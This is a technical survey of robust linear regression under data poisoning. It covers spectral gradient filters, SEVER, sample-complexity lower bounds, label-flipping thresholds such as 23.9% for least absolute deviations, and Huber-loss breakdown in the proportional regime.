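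## How many clean samples does a fast algorithm need?

The known polynomial-time algorithms need about d/ε² points to come close to the best possible error if the trainer knows the covariance of the features, and about d²/ε² if not. With fewer points they can often still keep the error bounded, but its size then depends on the features' condition number κ, the ratio of their largest to their smallest variance over all directions.

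Most of these algorithms build on the spectral filter, a way of averaging gradients that avoids the √d factor in the error of the geometric median and coordinate-wise rules.

### Poison that shifts the average inflates the variance

Suppose a fraction ε of the gradients is poisoned, and these all lie at distance D from the clean average in the same direction. They shift the overall average by εD and add about εD² to the variance in that direction. A shift of length s therefore adds about s²/ε to the variance. If 1% of the gradients are poisoned, a shift of 1 adds about 100, in any number of dimensions. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) bases its algorithms on this observation.

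An attacker might add 10,000 poisoned points to a million clean ones, in a regression with standard normal features and no label noise, to make least squares return a target model at distance r from the true one. At the target, the clean gradients have an average of length r. Their variance is 2r² along the line to the true model and r² in every perpendicular direction. The poisoned gradients have to cancel the clean average, so they must average 100r in the opposite direction. This raises the variance along the line from 2r² to at least 102r², which is easy to notice.

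The attack that defeats the geometric median fails here. Its poisoned points have zero gradient at the target, so they only shorten the average of all gradients by 1%.

An attacker with more poisoned points can use shorter gradients. With 10% poison, the variance along the line is about 11r². With a third, it is 3.3r², which is hard to distinguish from the variance of clean data. The filter can therefore tolerate poison only up to a certain fraction of the data, but that fraction stays constant as d grows.

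### How the filter works

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, use this version of the filter:

1. Subtract the average gradient from every gradient.
2. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
3. Give each example a score, the square of its component in that direction.
4. If the total score is below a threshold based on the variance of clean gradients, stop.
5. Otherwise, draw a random number between zero and the highest score, remove every example that scores at least that much, and start again.

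The random cut-off removes each example with a probability proportional to its score. If all poisoned gradients in the example above are equal, each poisoned example scores 10,000r², while clean examples average 3r². A single round then removes all 10,000 poisoned examples and about 300 of the million clean ones.

Even if a cleverer attacker spreads the scores out, most of the total score comes from poisoned points while the variance is well above its clean level, so each round removes more poisoned points than clean ones on average. When the filter stops, the variance is small in every direction, so the remaining poisoned points can shift the average only slightly. Some versions reduce the weight of high-scoring examples instead of removing them.

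The √d penalty disappears because the filter's error depends on the variance of clean gradients in a single direction, not on their full length. The error is of order √ε times the standard deviation in the worst direction, which is about 1.4r. With 1% poison, the error is roughly 0.14r, ignoring constants. The true average gradient has length r, so a step against the filtered average still brings the model closer to the truth.

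### Why it needs about d points

The filter works only if clean data doesn't look suspicious itself. Even when the true variance is 1 in every direction, some direction in a finite sample has a larger variance by chance. For normally distributed vectors, the largest is about (1 + √(d/N))²:

| Points per parameter, N/d | Largest variance in a clean sample |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 121 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.21 |
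| 10,000 | 1.02 |

With one point per hundred parameters, chance alone produces a variance above 102, the value the attack causes when r = 1. The trainer can't tell chance from an attack, so N must be at least of order d.

Reaching the smallest possible error requires more data. A shift of length ε adds only ε²/ε = ε to the variance. The trainer can detect it only if random fluctuations, which are about 2√(d/N), are smaller than ε, and this requires N to be of order d/ε².

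The trainer also needs to know the clean variance to within about ε. If the trainer knows only an upper bound on it, extra variance of order 1 can go unnoticed and allow a shift of order √ε rather than ε. With 1% poison, √ε is 0.1 and ε is 0.01.

### Filtering during training or after it

Robust gradient descent uses a robust average of the gradients at every training step, as in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018). *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that estimating the gradient robustly is enough for robust regression, though not necessarily at the best rate. The result holds if removing any small fraction of the clean data barely changes the average gradient, whatever the current model is.

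SEVER, the method of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, filters after training instead. It trains a model normally, computes each example's gradient at the final model, filters the examples once and retrains on the rest. It repeats these steps until the filter removes nothing.

In the small example with true weights (2, 1), one poisoned point moves the least-squares estimate to (−10, 10). At that estimate, the clean points have gradients (−12, 0), (0, 9) and (−3, −3), and the poisoned point has gradient (15, −6). The four gradients vary most along (0.96, −0.28), which gives the clean points scores of 133, 6 and 4 and the poisoned point a score of 259. The filter always removes the poisoned point, and more than 97% of the time it leaves at least two clean points, which is enough for retraining to recover (2, 1).

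SEVER's guarantee doesn't contain d. If the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most s in every direction, at every model the trainer allows, then with probability at least 9/10 the true average gradient at the final model has a length of order s√ε. The SEVER paper says about d/ε points are enough under suitable smoothness assumptions, ignoring logarithms. But Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart put SEVER among the methods that need at least d² points for regression.

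The condition is hard to meet because it must hold at every model. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart note that a model can differ from the true one in the direction of a single clean feature vector. If the distance is 1, that example has a residual of about √d and a gradient of length about d, so it alone adds d²/N to the variance. With 10,000 parameters and a million points, it adds 100, as much as the whole attack above. Keeping this below 1 at every model takes d² points. But very few examples cause the problem, and the later algorithms need less data because they ignore those examples.

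In SEVER's experiments, the attacker could only add points. The first experiment used linear regression to predict how strongly candidate drugs act on a protein. With 10% poison, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 on clean data. The second trained a spam classifier on emails from Enron. With 1% poison, SEVER misclassified 7.4% of test emails, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences and 3% for a model trained on clean data.

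Both datasets had fewer than two points per parameter, far below the theorem's requirement. The results therefore show that a filter can help even without a guarantee, but not that it would withstand an attack designed against it.

### The cost of finding the direction

Computing the full covariance matrix of N gradients takes about Nd² operations, which is too many for large models. An algorithm can avoid this by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix of gradients and its transpose, which gradually turns the vector towards the direction of greatest variance. Each multiplication takes only about Nd operations.

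*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, a filter whose running time is about Nd, ignoring logarithmic factors. It doesn't need an estimate of the clean variance, because it stops once the largest variance is no longer changing much. In the paper's tests, it was about 15 times faster than earlier filters with 1,000 parameters and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. The proof covers poisoned fractions below 1/12, but the method also worked with 20% poison in experiments.

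RandEigen's stopping rule is a clearer advance than its combination of speed and near-optimality. Lee and colleagues call it the first robust aggregator that is both this fast and nearly optimal, but *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) had already tackled the same task at similar speed, and Adil and colleagues use another such method from 2019.

The error bound for RandEigen is a constant times the largest standard deviation in the clean sample, which can depend on d even though the constant doesn't. If a training step averages 1,000 gradients of a model with a million parameters, and the gradients have variance 1 in every direction, the largest standard deviation in the sample is about 33. So a bound without d in it doesn't by itself make a defence safe when there are fewer gradients than parameters. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might do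 harm without shifting any single step by much.

### With known covariance

If the features have variance 1 in every direction and are uncorrelated, the average of y x over clean examples is exactly the true parameter vector. This is also the negative of the average gradient at θ = 0. A single use of the filter therefore gives an estimate of the true weights. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart prove that with about d/ε² points its error is of order

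ε log(1/ε) × √(σ² + r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise and r is the length of the true parameter vector.

This is poor when the weights are large, but the trainer can repeat the step from the new estimate, with r now the remaining distance. With 1% poison, ε log(1/ε) is 0.046. Ignoring constants, a model that starts 100σ away is 4.6σ away after one step, 0.22σ after two and 0.047σ after three.

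Using fresh data for each step would multiply the sample size by the number of steps. If the algorithm reuses the same data, the current model depends on that data, and a single clean example can have a huge gradient. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart solve this problem by setting aside examples with large residuals while they filter the rest. They return these examples to the dataset after each step, because more of them may be clean than poisoned. With about d/ε² points, the final error is of order σε log(1/ε), whatever the size of the true weights, compared with an optimum of order σε.

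### With unknown covariance

If the features have covariance Σ, the average clean gradient at θ is Σ(θ − θ*), where θ* is the true model. Without knowing Σ, the trainer can't use this gradient to calculate how far θ is from θ*, or tell how much clean gradients should vary.

As with the classical estimators, one remedy is to rescale the features using a robust estimate of Σ. A covariance matrix is the average of the N matrices x xᵀ, each with about d²/2 distinct entries, so estimating it robustly with a filter is like estimating a mean in d²/2 dimensions, which takes on the order of d² points.

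Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart's algorithm needs about d²/ε² examples for this step, and *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives a similar figure. These examples don't need labels, which could make them much cheaper to collect. After the rescaling, the regression needs only about d/ε² labelled examples and again has an error of order σε log(1/ε).

A rough estimate of Σ takes less data. According to *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025), about d points are enough in principle, while earlier polynomial-time methods needed about εd². Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, reduce this to about

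ε²d^(2+2δ) + d^(1+δ)

for any fixed δ > 0, and the estimated variance is within about 10% of the true one in every direction. Their algorithm certifies that no small fraction of the clean examples accounts for much of the variance in any direction. Its running time is N to a power of order 1/δ, so getting close to ε²d² points makes it extremely slow.

For a fixed poisoned fraction ε, this sample requirement is still of order d². When ε is below 1/√d, it is close to d, the number of samples that ordinary covariance estimation needs without poisoned data.

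### Where the condition on κ comes from

The fastest algorithms don't estimate the covariance, and their guarantees hold only when κ is small. Adil and colleagues attribute this restriction to how the filter's error compares with the gradient it has to estimate.

We scale the features so that their largest variance is 1 and their smallest is 1/κ. If the model is off by a distance r in the direction where the features vary least, the true average gradient has length r/κ. In the usual analysis of robust gradient descent, the filter's estimate of this gradient can be off by about r√ε. This error must be smaller than the gradient for the step to point the right way, so κ must be below 1/√ε, which is 10 when 1% of the data is poisoned.

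This analysis is too pessimistic. Because the features hardly vary in that direction, the residuals have a standard deviation of only r/√κ, and the gradients have the same standard deviation up to a constant factor. The filter's error is therefore about √ε r/√κ, which is smaller than r/κ when κ is below 1/ε, or 100 in this example. By measuring errors in the model's predictions instead of its parameters, Jambulapati, Li and colleagues proved in 2021 that this weaker condition is sufficient.

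The same calculation gives the final error. Label noise keeps the residuals at σ or more, so the filter's error never falls below about √ε σ. Progress stops when r/κ reaches this level, and the prediction error, r/√κ, is then

σ√(εκ).

A condition number of 100 is not unusual. If just two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.98, the covariance matrix has a condition number of at least 99, even if no other features are correlated.

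### Near-linear time with d/ε⁴ points

The 2021 algorithm had the better condition and the better error, but its proof needed about d²/ε³ points. Jambulapati and colleagues asked whether this was unavoidable. In 2026, Adil and colleagues proved that when the features are normally distributed, the same algorithm, which alternates between fitting the model and filtering the data, needs only about d/ε⁴ points. It runs in time of order Nd√κ/ε, ignoring logarithms, and with probability at least 9/10 its error is of order σ√(εκ), if εκ is below some constant.

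Faster and less data-hungry methods already existed for small κ. They need only about d/ε points, but their error grows like σ√ε κ. With 1% poison, ignoring constants:

| Condition number κ | Error with d/ε points | Error with d/ε⁴ points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1σ | 0.1σ |
| 4 | 0.4σ | 0.2σ |
| 9 | 0.9σ | 0.3σ |
| 49 | No guarantee | 0.7σ |

The proof handles individual clean examples with huge gradients by showing that, for every direction u in which the model might be wrong, the gradients have bounded variance once at most an ε² fraction of the examples is set aside. These are the examples whose feature vectors are very long or have an unusually large component along u.

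The earlier proof bounded the whole covariance matrix at once, and its chance of failure for one direction u was about e^(−N/d). There are effectively e^d directions to cover, so the proof needed N of order d². Adil and colleagues instead bound the variance along one direction v at a time, and split v into a part along u and a part perpendicular to u. For normal features these two parts are independent. The chance of failure then falls to about e^(−ε²N), so about d/ε² points are enough for this step.

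The factor 1/ε⁴ comes from the step where the proof counts the examples to set aside. This step requires the observed share in every direction to be within about ε² of its expected value, and the general inequality used for this needs d/(ε²)² points. A standard version of the inequality, designed for rare events, would need only about d/ε² points. This suggests that the theorem can be improved, though the rest of the proof would have to be checked at this sample size.

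### Evidence from statistical queries

No one has proved that polynomial-time algorithms need more data than the best possible estimator. The existing lower bounds apply only to restricted classes of algorithms.

A statistical-query algorithm uses averages rather than individual examples. It can query the average of any bounded function of an example, and it receives an answer correct to within a tolerance τ. Simulating such an answer with real data takes about 1/τ² examples. Gradient descent and filtering are both statistical-query algorithms, and Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart say that all the recent algorithms for robust high-dimensional estimation are too.

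They prove that when the features are normal with unknown covariance and the noise has variance at most 1, any such algorithm with error well below √ε needs either exponentially many queries or a query that takes about d² examples to simulate. Adil and colleagues extend this to larger condition numbers κ, where the same holds for errors well below √(εκ). The fast algorithms that use far fewer than d² examples therefore already have about the best error that methods of this kind can reach with so few.

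In the proof, the true weight vector points in a random direction v that the algorithm doesn't know. Given the label, the clean features differ from a standard normal distribution only along v, and the attacker adds poison so that the first three moments (the averages of the first, second and third powers) match those of the normal distribution. The algorithm then has to detect a difference in the fourth moments. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√d, which becomes about 1/d² when raised to the fourth power. An answer about one direction is therefore useful for another only if the tolerance is below about 1/d, and reaching that tolerance takes about d² examples.

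These theorems don't rely on any unproved conjecture, but they leave two gaps. First, an algorithm that works with individual examples could escape them. Gaussian elimination does so on some other problems. Second, the bound is weak for small amounts of poison. In the version from Adil and colleagues, the number of examples is

d²/(√κ e^(O(1/ε))),

where O(1/ε) means some constant times 1/ε. With a million parameters, d² is 10¹². At ε = 1%, with a constant of 1, the exponential is about 10⁴³, so the bound says nothing. It becomes useful only when ε is of order 1/log d or more.

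### Evidence from low-degree polynomials

Adil and colleagues also study the case where εκ is large and the fast algorithms have no guarantee. Their second lower bound is for the task of telling two datasets apart. In one, the labels are independent of the features. In the other, the clean labels depend on the features along a hidden direction, where the features have variance 1/κ. The attacker adds points to this second dataset with the opposite correlation and a variance of about 1/ε along the same direction, so that the two datasets agree in their first three moments. This match is possible only if εκ is at least 1 − ε, because otherwise the added points would need a covariance matrix that can't exist.

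They prove that no polynomial of low degree in the data can separate the two cases unless the number of points is at least about

min(dε²κ², ε²d²).

Low-degree polynomials cover many algorithms based on averages, correlations and eigenvectors. A regression algorithm that recovers the true model with an error below a tenth of the signal's strength would distinguish the two cases. With fewer points, efficient algorithms may therefore do little better than a model with all weights at zero. The bound holds even under Huber contamination.

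The step from polynomials to all efficient algorithms is a conjecture. Adil and colleagues note that a 2025 paper found a counterexample to a version of it, but they still regard the method as useful initial evidence.

With a million parameters and 1% poison, the bound is 100κ² points for κ up to 1,000 and 100 million points for any larger κ. At κ = 100 it is a million points, which any method needs anyway, and at κ = 300 it is 9 million. When κ is above √d, here 1,000, the bound nearly matches the number of points that Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues need for a rough covariance estimate, and κ no longer matters once they have that estimate. For κ between 100 and 1,000, no known efficient algorithm comes close to the bound, and Adil and colleagues leave open whether one exists.

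### A million parameters and 1% poison

For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1%, the known guarantees are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms in the sample sizes:

| Points N | Fast algorithm, known covariance | Fast algorithm, unknown covariance | Unlimited computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ (d) | About σ | None | About σ |
| 10⁸ (d/ε) | 0.1σ | 0.1κσ, for κ up to about 10 | 0.1σ |
| 10¹⁰ (d/ε²) | 0.05σ | 0.1σ for any κ, but only in theory | 0.01σ |
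| 10¹⁴ (d/ε⁴) | 0.05σ | 0.1√κ σ, for κ up to about 100, in near-linear time | 0.01σ |
| 10¹⁶ (d²/ε²) | 0.05σ | 0.05σ for any κ | 0.01σ |

When the number of points is of order d, ordinary sampling error alone is about σ, so even an algorithm with unlimited computing time can do little more than prevent a breakdown. Ten billion points are enough to reduce the error to about 0.05σ if the covariance is known, but the same guarantee requires a million times as many if it is unknown. At four bytes per number, the features would take up 40 petabytes in the first case and 40 zettabytes in the second.

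The entry "only in theory" refers to rescaling with a rough covariance estimate. With δ = 1/6, the algorithm from Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues needs about 10¹⁰ points, but its running time is N to a power of order 6, or 10⁶⁰ steps if the constant in the exponent is 1. At this poisoned fraction, rescaling needs fewer points than the algorithm from Adil and colleagues until d approaches 10¹², and it works for any κ. Their algorithm's advantage is that a computer could run it, given the data.

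Knowing the covariance therefore reduces the number of samples needed by more than any algorithmic improvement so far. A trainer with trusted unlabelled examples can estimate the covariance by ordinary averaging, which takes on the order of d examples for a rough estimate and d/ε² for an accurate one. The trainer then needs to defend only the labelled data against poisoning.

*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) makes progress on a related problem, estimating a mean with only k nonzero coordinates. For a broad class of isotropic distributions, it gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees an error close to ε with a sample size that depends on d only through its logarithm. For regression with unknown covariance, there appears to be no newer result that narrows the gap between d and d².

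## What changes when the attacker controls only the labels?

An attacker who controls only the labels has to corrupt a constant fraction of the data, however many parameters the model has. Least absolute deviations fits a model by minimising the sum of absolute residuals. If the features are normally distributed, the uncorrupted labels have no noise and data is plentiful, it recovers the true model exactly as long as fewer than 23.9% of the labels are wrong.

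This result and the others below assume that the attacker cannot change the features. If the attacker can, a single extreme point can defeat least absolute deviations, just as it defeats least squares. The assumption is reasonable when, for example, a company measures the features itself and pays strangers to label them. It fails for data from the open web, where whoever posts an image or a text controls its features. Hoang therefore argues against treating label-flipping as the standard test of a defence.

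### The lost alignment

An attacker who chooses the features can align all the poisoned gradients, which gains a factor of about √d per point. An attacker who only relabels clean points is limited to the directions those points already have, so Hoang estimates that label-flipping is √d times less harmful in high dimensions.

This is a heuristic, and it doesn't apply to every attack. If an attacker relabels clean points to fit a target exactly, those points can make the target stationary under the geometric median as well as any other points can. But, as with poison that looks like clean data, training is unlikely to end at the target, because the target doesn't minimise the loss that training lowers.

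To control where training ends, the attacker has to move the minimum of the training loss. In high dimension, normally distributed feature vectors all have lengths close to √d, so training with the geometric median minimises a loss nearly proportional to the sum of absolute residuals. The clipped mean does the same when the clipping length is small. The threshold for least absolute deviations therefore also indicates how many labels the attacker must change to move the minimum under these two rules.

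### Where 23.9% comes from

Let θ* be the true model, θ any other model and v the difference between them. Moving from θ* to θ has two effects on the sum of absolute residuals:

1. At a point with a correct label, the residual grows from zero to |v·x|.
2. At a point with a wrong label, the residual shrinks by at most |v·x|. It shrinks by exactly that much if θ fits the wrong label.

The true model therefore has the smallest loss if, for every v, the corrupted points account for less than half of the sum of |v·x| over all points. Mizera and Müller use this criterion for fixed features. It also gives the best attack, in which the attacker picks a target model, finds the points where its predictions differ most from the true model's, and relabels them to fit the target.

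For example, suppose a model has one parameter with true weight 2, and four points have features 1, 1, 1 and 5. The last point's feature is five eighths of the sum of the features, so its label alone determines the fit. If the attacker changes that label from 10 to 50, the sum of absolute residuals is 40 at the true weight but 24 at a weight of 10.

Normal features rarely produce such dominant points. For any v, the projection v·x is normal, and dividing it by the length of v gives a standard normal variable z. The points with |z| above a cut-off c carry a share of the total equal to

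∫ z e^(−z²/2) dz from c to ∞, divided by the same integral from 0 to ∞,

which is e^(−c²/2). This share is one half when c = √(2 ln 2), or about 1.177, and a standard normal variable exceeds 1.177 in size 23.9% of the time.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this calculation because the projection of a normal vector onto any line is normally distributed, whatever the dimension. Choosing which points to relabel helps the attacker only a little. The most useful 23.9% of the points have projections about 3.2 times as large, on average, as the rest. With 10,000 parameters, choosing the features would give the attacker an advantage of a factor of about 100.

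Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007) discovered this threshold in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, while studying privacy. In their problem, someone asks a confidential database many random questions and tries to reconstruct its contents even though some of the answers are arbitrarily wrong. In regression terms, the questions are the features, the answers are the labels and the database is the true model. Linear programming, the "LP" in the title, computes the fit in polynomial time.

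They cover all directions v by checking a finite grid of them. The grid grows exponentially with d, but the chance of failure in any one direction shrinks exponentially with N, so a constant number of points per parameter is enough. That number grows as the poisoned fraction ε nears the 23.9% threshold. If ε is below the threshold by η, their proof needs about 2πd/η³ points. Karmalkar and Price (2018), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, reduce this to order d/η². If only k of the weights are nonzero, a version that limits the total size of the weights needs a number of points proportional to k log(d/k) for a fixed margin η.

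Dwork and colleagues show that an attacker who relabels slightly more than the threshold of 23.9% of the points can give any target model chosen in advance a lower loss than the true model. With many points per parameter, the target then minimises the loss, so the attacker can make the regression return it by changing only the labels.

Karmalkar and Price tried a version of the attack on 1,000 points with one feature and a true weight of 100, setting the largest labels to zero. Least absolute deviations and the gradient-filtering algorithm of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart both failed at the predicted fraction, while a 2015 method that repeatedly discards badly fitting points failed at a smaller one. Some slow estimators tolerate any fraction below one half, but Karmalkar and Price leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can.

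The threshold depends on how the features are distributed. When every feature is +1 or −1 at random, the threshold is lower but still positive and independent of d. In Mizera and Müller's design with d equal groups of examples, it falls to about 1/(2d).

If the uncorrupted labels are also noisy, the fit is no longer exact. For N of order d/η², Karmalkar and Price bound the distance from the true model by a constant times the average size of the noise, divided by η. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses this noise too, but it doesn't shrink as N grows. They also show that some choices of noise cause an error as large as the average noise, up to a constant factor.

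### Corruption chosen without seeing the data

In the attack above, the attacker looks at the features to find the most useful points. If the attacker must instead choose the points before seeing any features, but can then set their labels freely, the chosen points account for only their proportional share of the sum of |v·x| in every direction v. Dwork and colleagues prove that least absolute deviations then withstands any corrupted fraction below 50%.

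If the sizes and signs of the label errors are also independent of the features, the method can withstand any fraction of wrong labels below 100%. Dwork and colleagues prove this for errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. For a given v, moving along v improves the fit to about half of the wrong labels and worsens it for the other half, so their effects nearly cancel, while the fit to every correct label worsens. A small minority of correct labels then determines the outcome, provided there are enough points per parameter.

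The difference between these attackers explains some experimental results that seemed to contradict the 23.9% threshold. Candès and colleagues had recovered models when up to 35% of the labels were wrong, using four data points per parameter. Dwork and colleagues point out that the errors in those experiments did not depend on the features or the true model.

A loss that does better against one kind of attacker can do worse against another. *The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2010) studies the sum of |residual|^p for p between 0 and 1. Against an attacker who sees everything, the threshold rises from 23.9% at p = 1 (least absolute deviations) towards 50% as p approaches 0, because a smaller p reduces the influence of points with large projections. But if the attacker fixes the corrupted points and the signs of their errors in advance, the threshold is 100%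 at p = 1 and two thirds for every p below 1.

The lower figure comes from very large errors. When p is below 1, the loss flattens at large residuals, so corrupted labels that oppose a move along v can have almost no effect if their errors are huge. The half of the corrupted points that favour the move keep their full effect. The true model is then safe only if half of the corrupted points weigh less than all the clean points combined, which means ε/2 < 1 − ε. These losses are also nonconvex, and Karmalkar and Price say minimising them appears to be NP-hard in general.

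### A fixed number of points per parameter

The thresholds above assume many points per parameter. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (Donoho and Montanari, 2015) studies the proportional regime, where N and d grow together with N/d fixed at a number m. The features are independent standard normals (up to scale), and a fraction ε of the labels have errors from an arbitrary distribution instead of normal noise. The errors are independent of the features, which models an attacker who can't see the data.

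The trainer uses the Huber loss, a compromise between least squares and least absolute deviations, with the same cut-off between its quadratic and linear parts for every example. When the noise is normal and data is plentiful, least absolute deviations needs more than one and a half times as many points as least squares for the same precision. The trainer picks the cut-off that minimizes the variance under the worst contamination.

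The answer depends on the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one observation locates the centre of the noise distribution. For noise with density f, it is the integral of f′²/f. A standard normal distribution has Fisher information 1, and contamination can reduce it. Let I be the smallest Fisher information that contamination at rate ε can produce. Huber showed in 1964 that when data is plentiful, the worst-case variance is 1/I, which is finite for every ε below 100%.

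In the proportional regime, Donoho and Montanari prove that the worst-case variance is instead

V = 1/(I − 1/m), if mI is greater than 1,

and that it has no upper limit if mI is 1 or less. The product mI is the information per parameter. V is in units where each estimated weight has variance Vσ²/N, with σ the standard deviation of the clean noise. At two points per parameter:

| Poisoned fraction ε | Least information I | Worst-case variance V |
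|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 5.8 |
| 15% | 0.57 | 13.9 |
| 18.75% | 0.51 | 136 |
| 19.24% or more | 0.50 or less | No limit |

Even an attacker who can't see the data can therefore defeat the Huber loss by corrupting about a fifth of the labels when m = 2. More data raises this limit quickly. Solving mI = 1 gives a breakdown at 40% for m = 4 and 46% for m = 5. The 40% figure is consistent with the experiments that succeeded at 35%. Huber mentioned that crystallographers advise keeping at least five observations per parameter, which Donoho and Montanari call very good advice.

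The theorem requires m to be above a minimum that the proof doesn't specify, though numerical calculations suggest it is π/2. It also gives the best result only within the Huber family. Donoho and Montanari note that other estimators could be far more robust beyond the breakdown point. Their lower bound for M-estimators is 1/((1 − 1/m)I), which is only about 4 for m = 2 and ε = 18.75%, compared with 136 for the Huber loss. The gap leaves room for a better loss but doesn't prove that one exists.

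### How errors in some weights become noise for the others

The formula follows from an idea called effective noise. The residual of an example left out of the fit combines the example's label noise with the model's error on its features, which is the sum of the errors in all d weights, each multiplied by the corresponding feature. Because the features are normal, the model's error acts like additional normal noise. This added noise is negligible when there are many points per parameter, but in the proportional regime it is about as large as the label noise.

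Set σ = 1 and let τ² be the variance of the additional noise. Each of the d weights has variance V/N, so

τ² = dV/N = V/m.

The worst contamination consists of arbitrarily large errors, to which the additional noise makes no difference. It does raise the variance of the clean noise from 1 to 1 + τ², and this multiplies Huber's classical variance by the same factor:

V = (1 + τ²)/I = (1 + V/m)/I.

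Solving for V gives 1/(I − 1/m).

The breakdown is therefore a feedback loop in which errors in the weights add noise, which causes further errors. Each unit of additional variance produces another 1/(mI) units. If mI is greater than 1, these contributions shrink and their sum is finite. Otherwise they do not shrink, and the variance grows without limit.

Donoho and Montanari make this rigorous with approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose steps they can analyse exactly in the proportional regime and whose final estimate is the same as the Huber estimate. The variance τ² after one step determines the variance after the next. In the worst case, one step changes τ² to (1 + τ²)/(mI), which is the feedback loop above.

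### The simulation

Donoho and Montanari tested the theory with 500 observations and 250 parameters, so m = 2. The contaminated labels had errors of +μ or −μ with equal probability. The table gives the standard error of the estimated weights, in units of σ/√N:

| Size of the errors μ | 5% contaminated | 18.75% contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 3.51 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 5.56 |
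| 20 | 1.86 | 8.73 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 37.9 |
| Worst case in theory | 1.84 | 11.7 |

At 5% contamination, larger errors do no further harm once μ reaches 5, and the results closely match the theory. At 18.75%, just below the breakdown point, the standard error keeps growing as μ increases and ends at more than three times the theoretical limit.

The small sample probably explains the excess. If each label is contaminated independently, a dataset of 500 points has 94 contaminated labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. The breakdown point corresponds to 96 contaminated labels, so more than a third of the datasets would exceed it and could fail, even though the average is below it.

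### Few points and an attacker who sees the data

An attacker who can see the features needs to corrupt fewer labels when data is limited, because some directions v then have unusually unequal projections by chance. None of the papers above gives the exact threshold for this case, but we can calculate a fraction of corrupted labels that least absolute deviations is guaranteed to tolerate, again for noiseless labels.

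The calculation treats the N projections v·x as a vector with N entries. As v varies, these vectors fill a random d-dimensional subspace. An attack can succeed only if the subspace contains a vector whose largest P entries, in absolute value, add up to at least as much as the rest. A theorem by Gordon gives a condition under which a random subspace almost certainly avoids such vectors. Here it requires that, for some ν ≥ 0,

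2(1 + ν²)Q(ν) − 2νφ(ν) + 8νφ(c) < 1 − d/N,

where φ is the standard normal density, Q(ν) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds ν, and c is the cut-off that such a variable exceeds in size with probability ε. When N/d is large, the condition holds for ε up to about

0.239 − 0.42√(d/N).

Getting within one percentage point of the full threshold therefore takes about 1,800 points per parameter.

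The next table compares this guarantee with the breakdown point from Donoho and Montanari's formula. The two methods are comparable because the best cut-off in the Huber loss shrinks to zero at the breakdown point, which turns the loss into least absolute deviations.

| Points per parameter, N/d | Tolerated for certain if the attacker sees the data | Breakdown if the errors are independent of the features |
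|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5% | 19% |
| 10 | 13% | 61% |
| 100 | 20% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 96% |
| No limit | 23.9% | 100% |

The true threshold for an attacker who sees the data is between the guarantee and 23.9% (19% when N/d is 2). Even the guarantee is much higher than the fraction needed by an attacker who controls the features. At 100 points per parameter, with a million points in total, relabelling just under 200,000 does not change the result. An attacker who can add points with parallel features needs only about 8,000 to move the minimum of the loss under the clipped mean.

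### Later exact results

Donoho and Montanari's formula gives the worst-case error, but the actual error depends on the noise distribution, which the trainer doesn't know. *Asymptotic normality of robust M-estimators with convex penalty* (Bellec, Shen and Zhang, 2021) shows how to estimate the error in each weight from the data alone and use it to construct confidence intervals. The method adds a penalty on the weights, then corrects for the resulting bias. It also covers models with more parameters than training points, for which the Huber loss has no unique minimum without a penalty.

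These results assume that the noise is independent of the features. In practice its size often varies: predictions of house prices, for example, tend to be further off for expensive houses. Zhou, Venkataramanan and Zou (2026), in *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity*, analyse the Huber loss in the proportional regime when the label is

y = θ*·x + s(γ·x) e,

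where e is random noise with mean zero, γ is a fixed vector and s is a function that sets the size of the noise. They find that the estimate is no longer centred on the true model θ*. Its centre is θ* + νγ, where ν is a number that they calculate from three equations. They also obtain the exact variance around this centre.

The shift occurs when the noise is lopsided. Suppose that 10% of the errors are large and positive, and the rest are slightly negative so that the average is zero. The Huber loss limits the effect of the large errors, so the average effect of all the errors becomes negative. The size of this effect varies with γ·x, so the regression wrongly fits it as an effect of the features. The shift disappears if the noise is symmetric or has the same size everywhere. It also disappears for least squares, which doesn't limit large errors.

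Zhou and colleagues simulated noise of this kind with 4,000 observations and 500 parameters, setting 10% of the errors to a large positive value. The estimates of individual weights were visibly off-centre in the predicted direction. Increasing N doesn't remove the shift if d grows in proportion.

The analysis identifies a way to harm Huber regression that Donoho and Montanari's model excludes, although it isn't about attackers. In their model, contamination is independent of the features, so it can only increase the estimate's variance. An attacker who sees the features can move the estimate in a chosen direction by making one-sided label errors larger for some kinds of example than for others.

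## What happens when the model has more parameters than there are clean points?

Once the number of parameters d exceeds the number of clean points H, extra parameters hardly help an attacker against the geometric median, because the number of poisoned points needed to make a chosen model stationary levels off at about √H. The attacker then needs to poison only about 1% of the data when there are 10,000 clean points, 0.1% when there are a million, and 0.003% when there are a billion.

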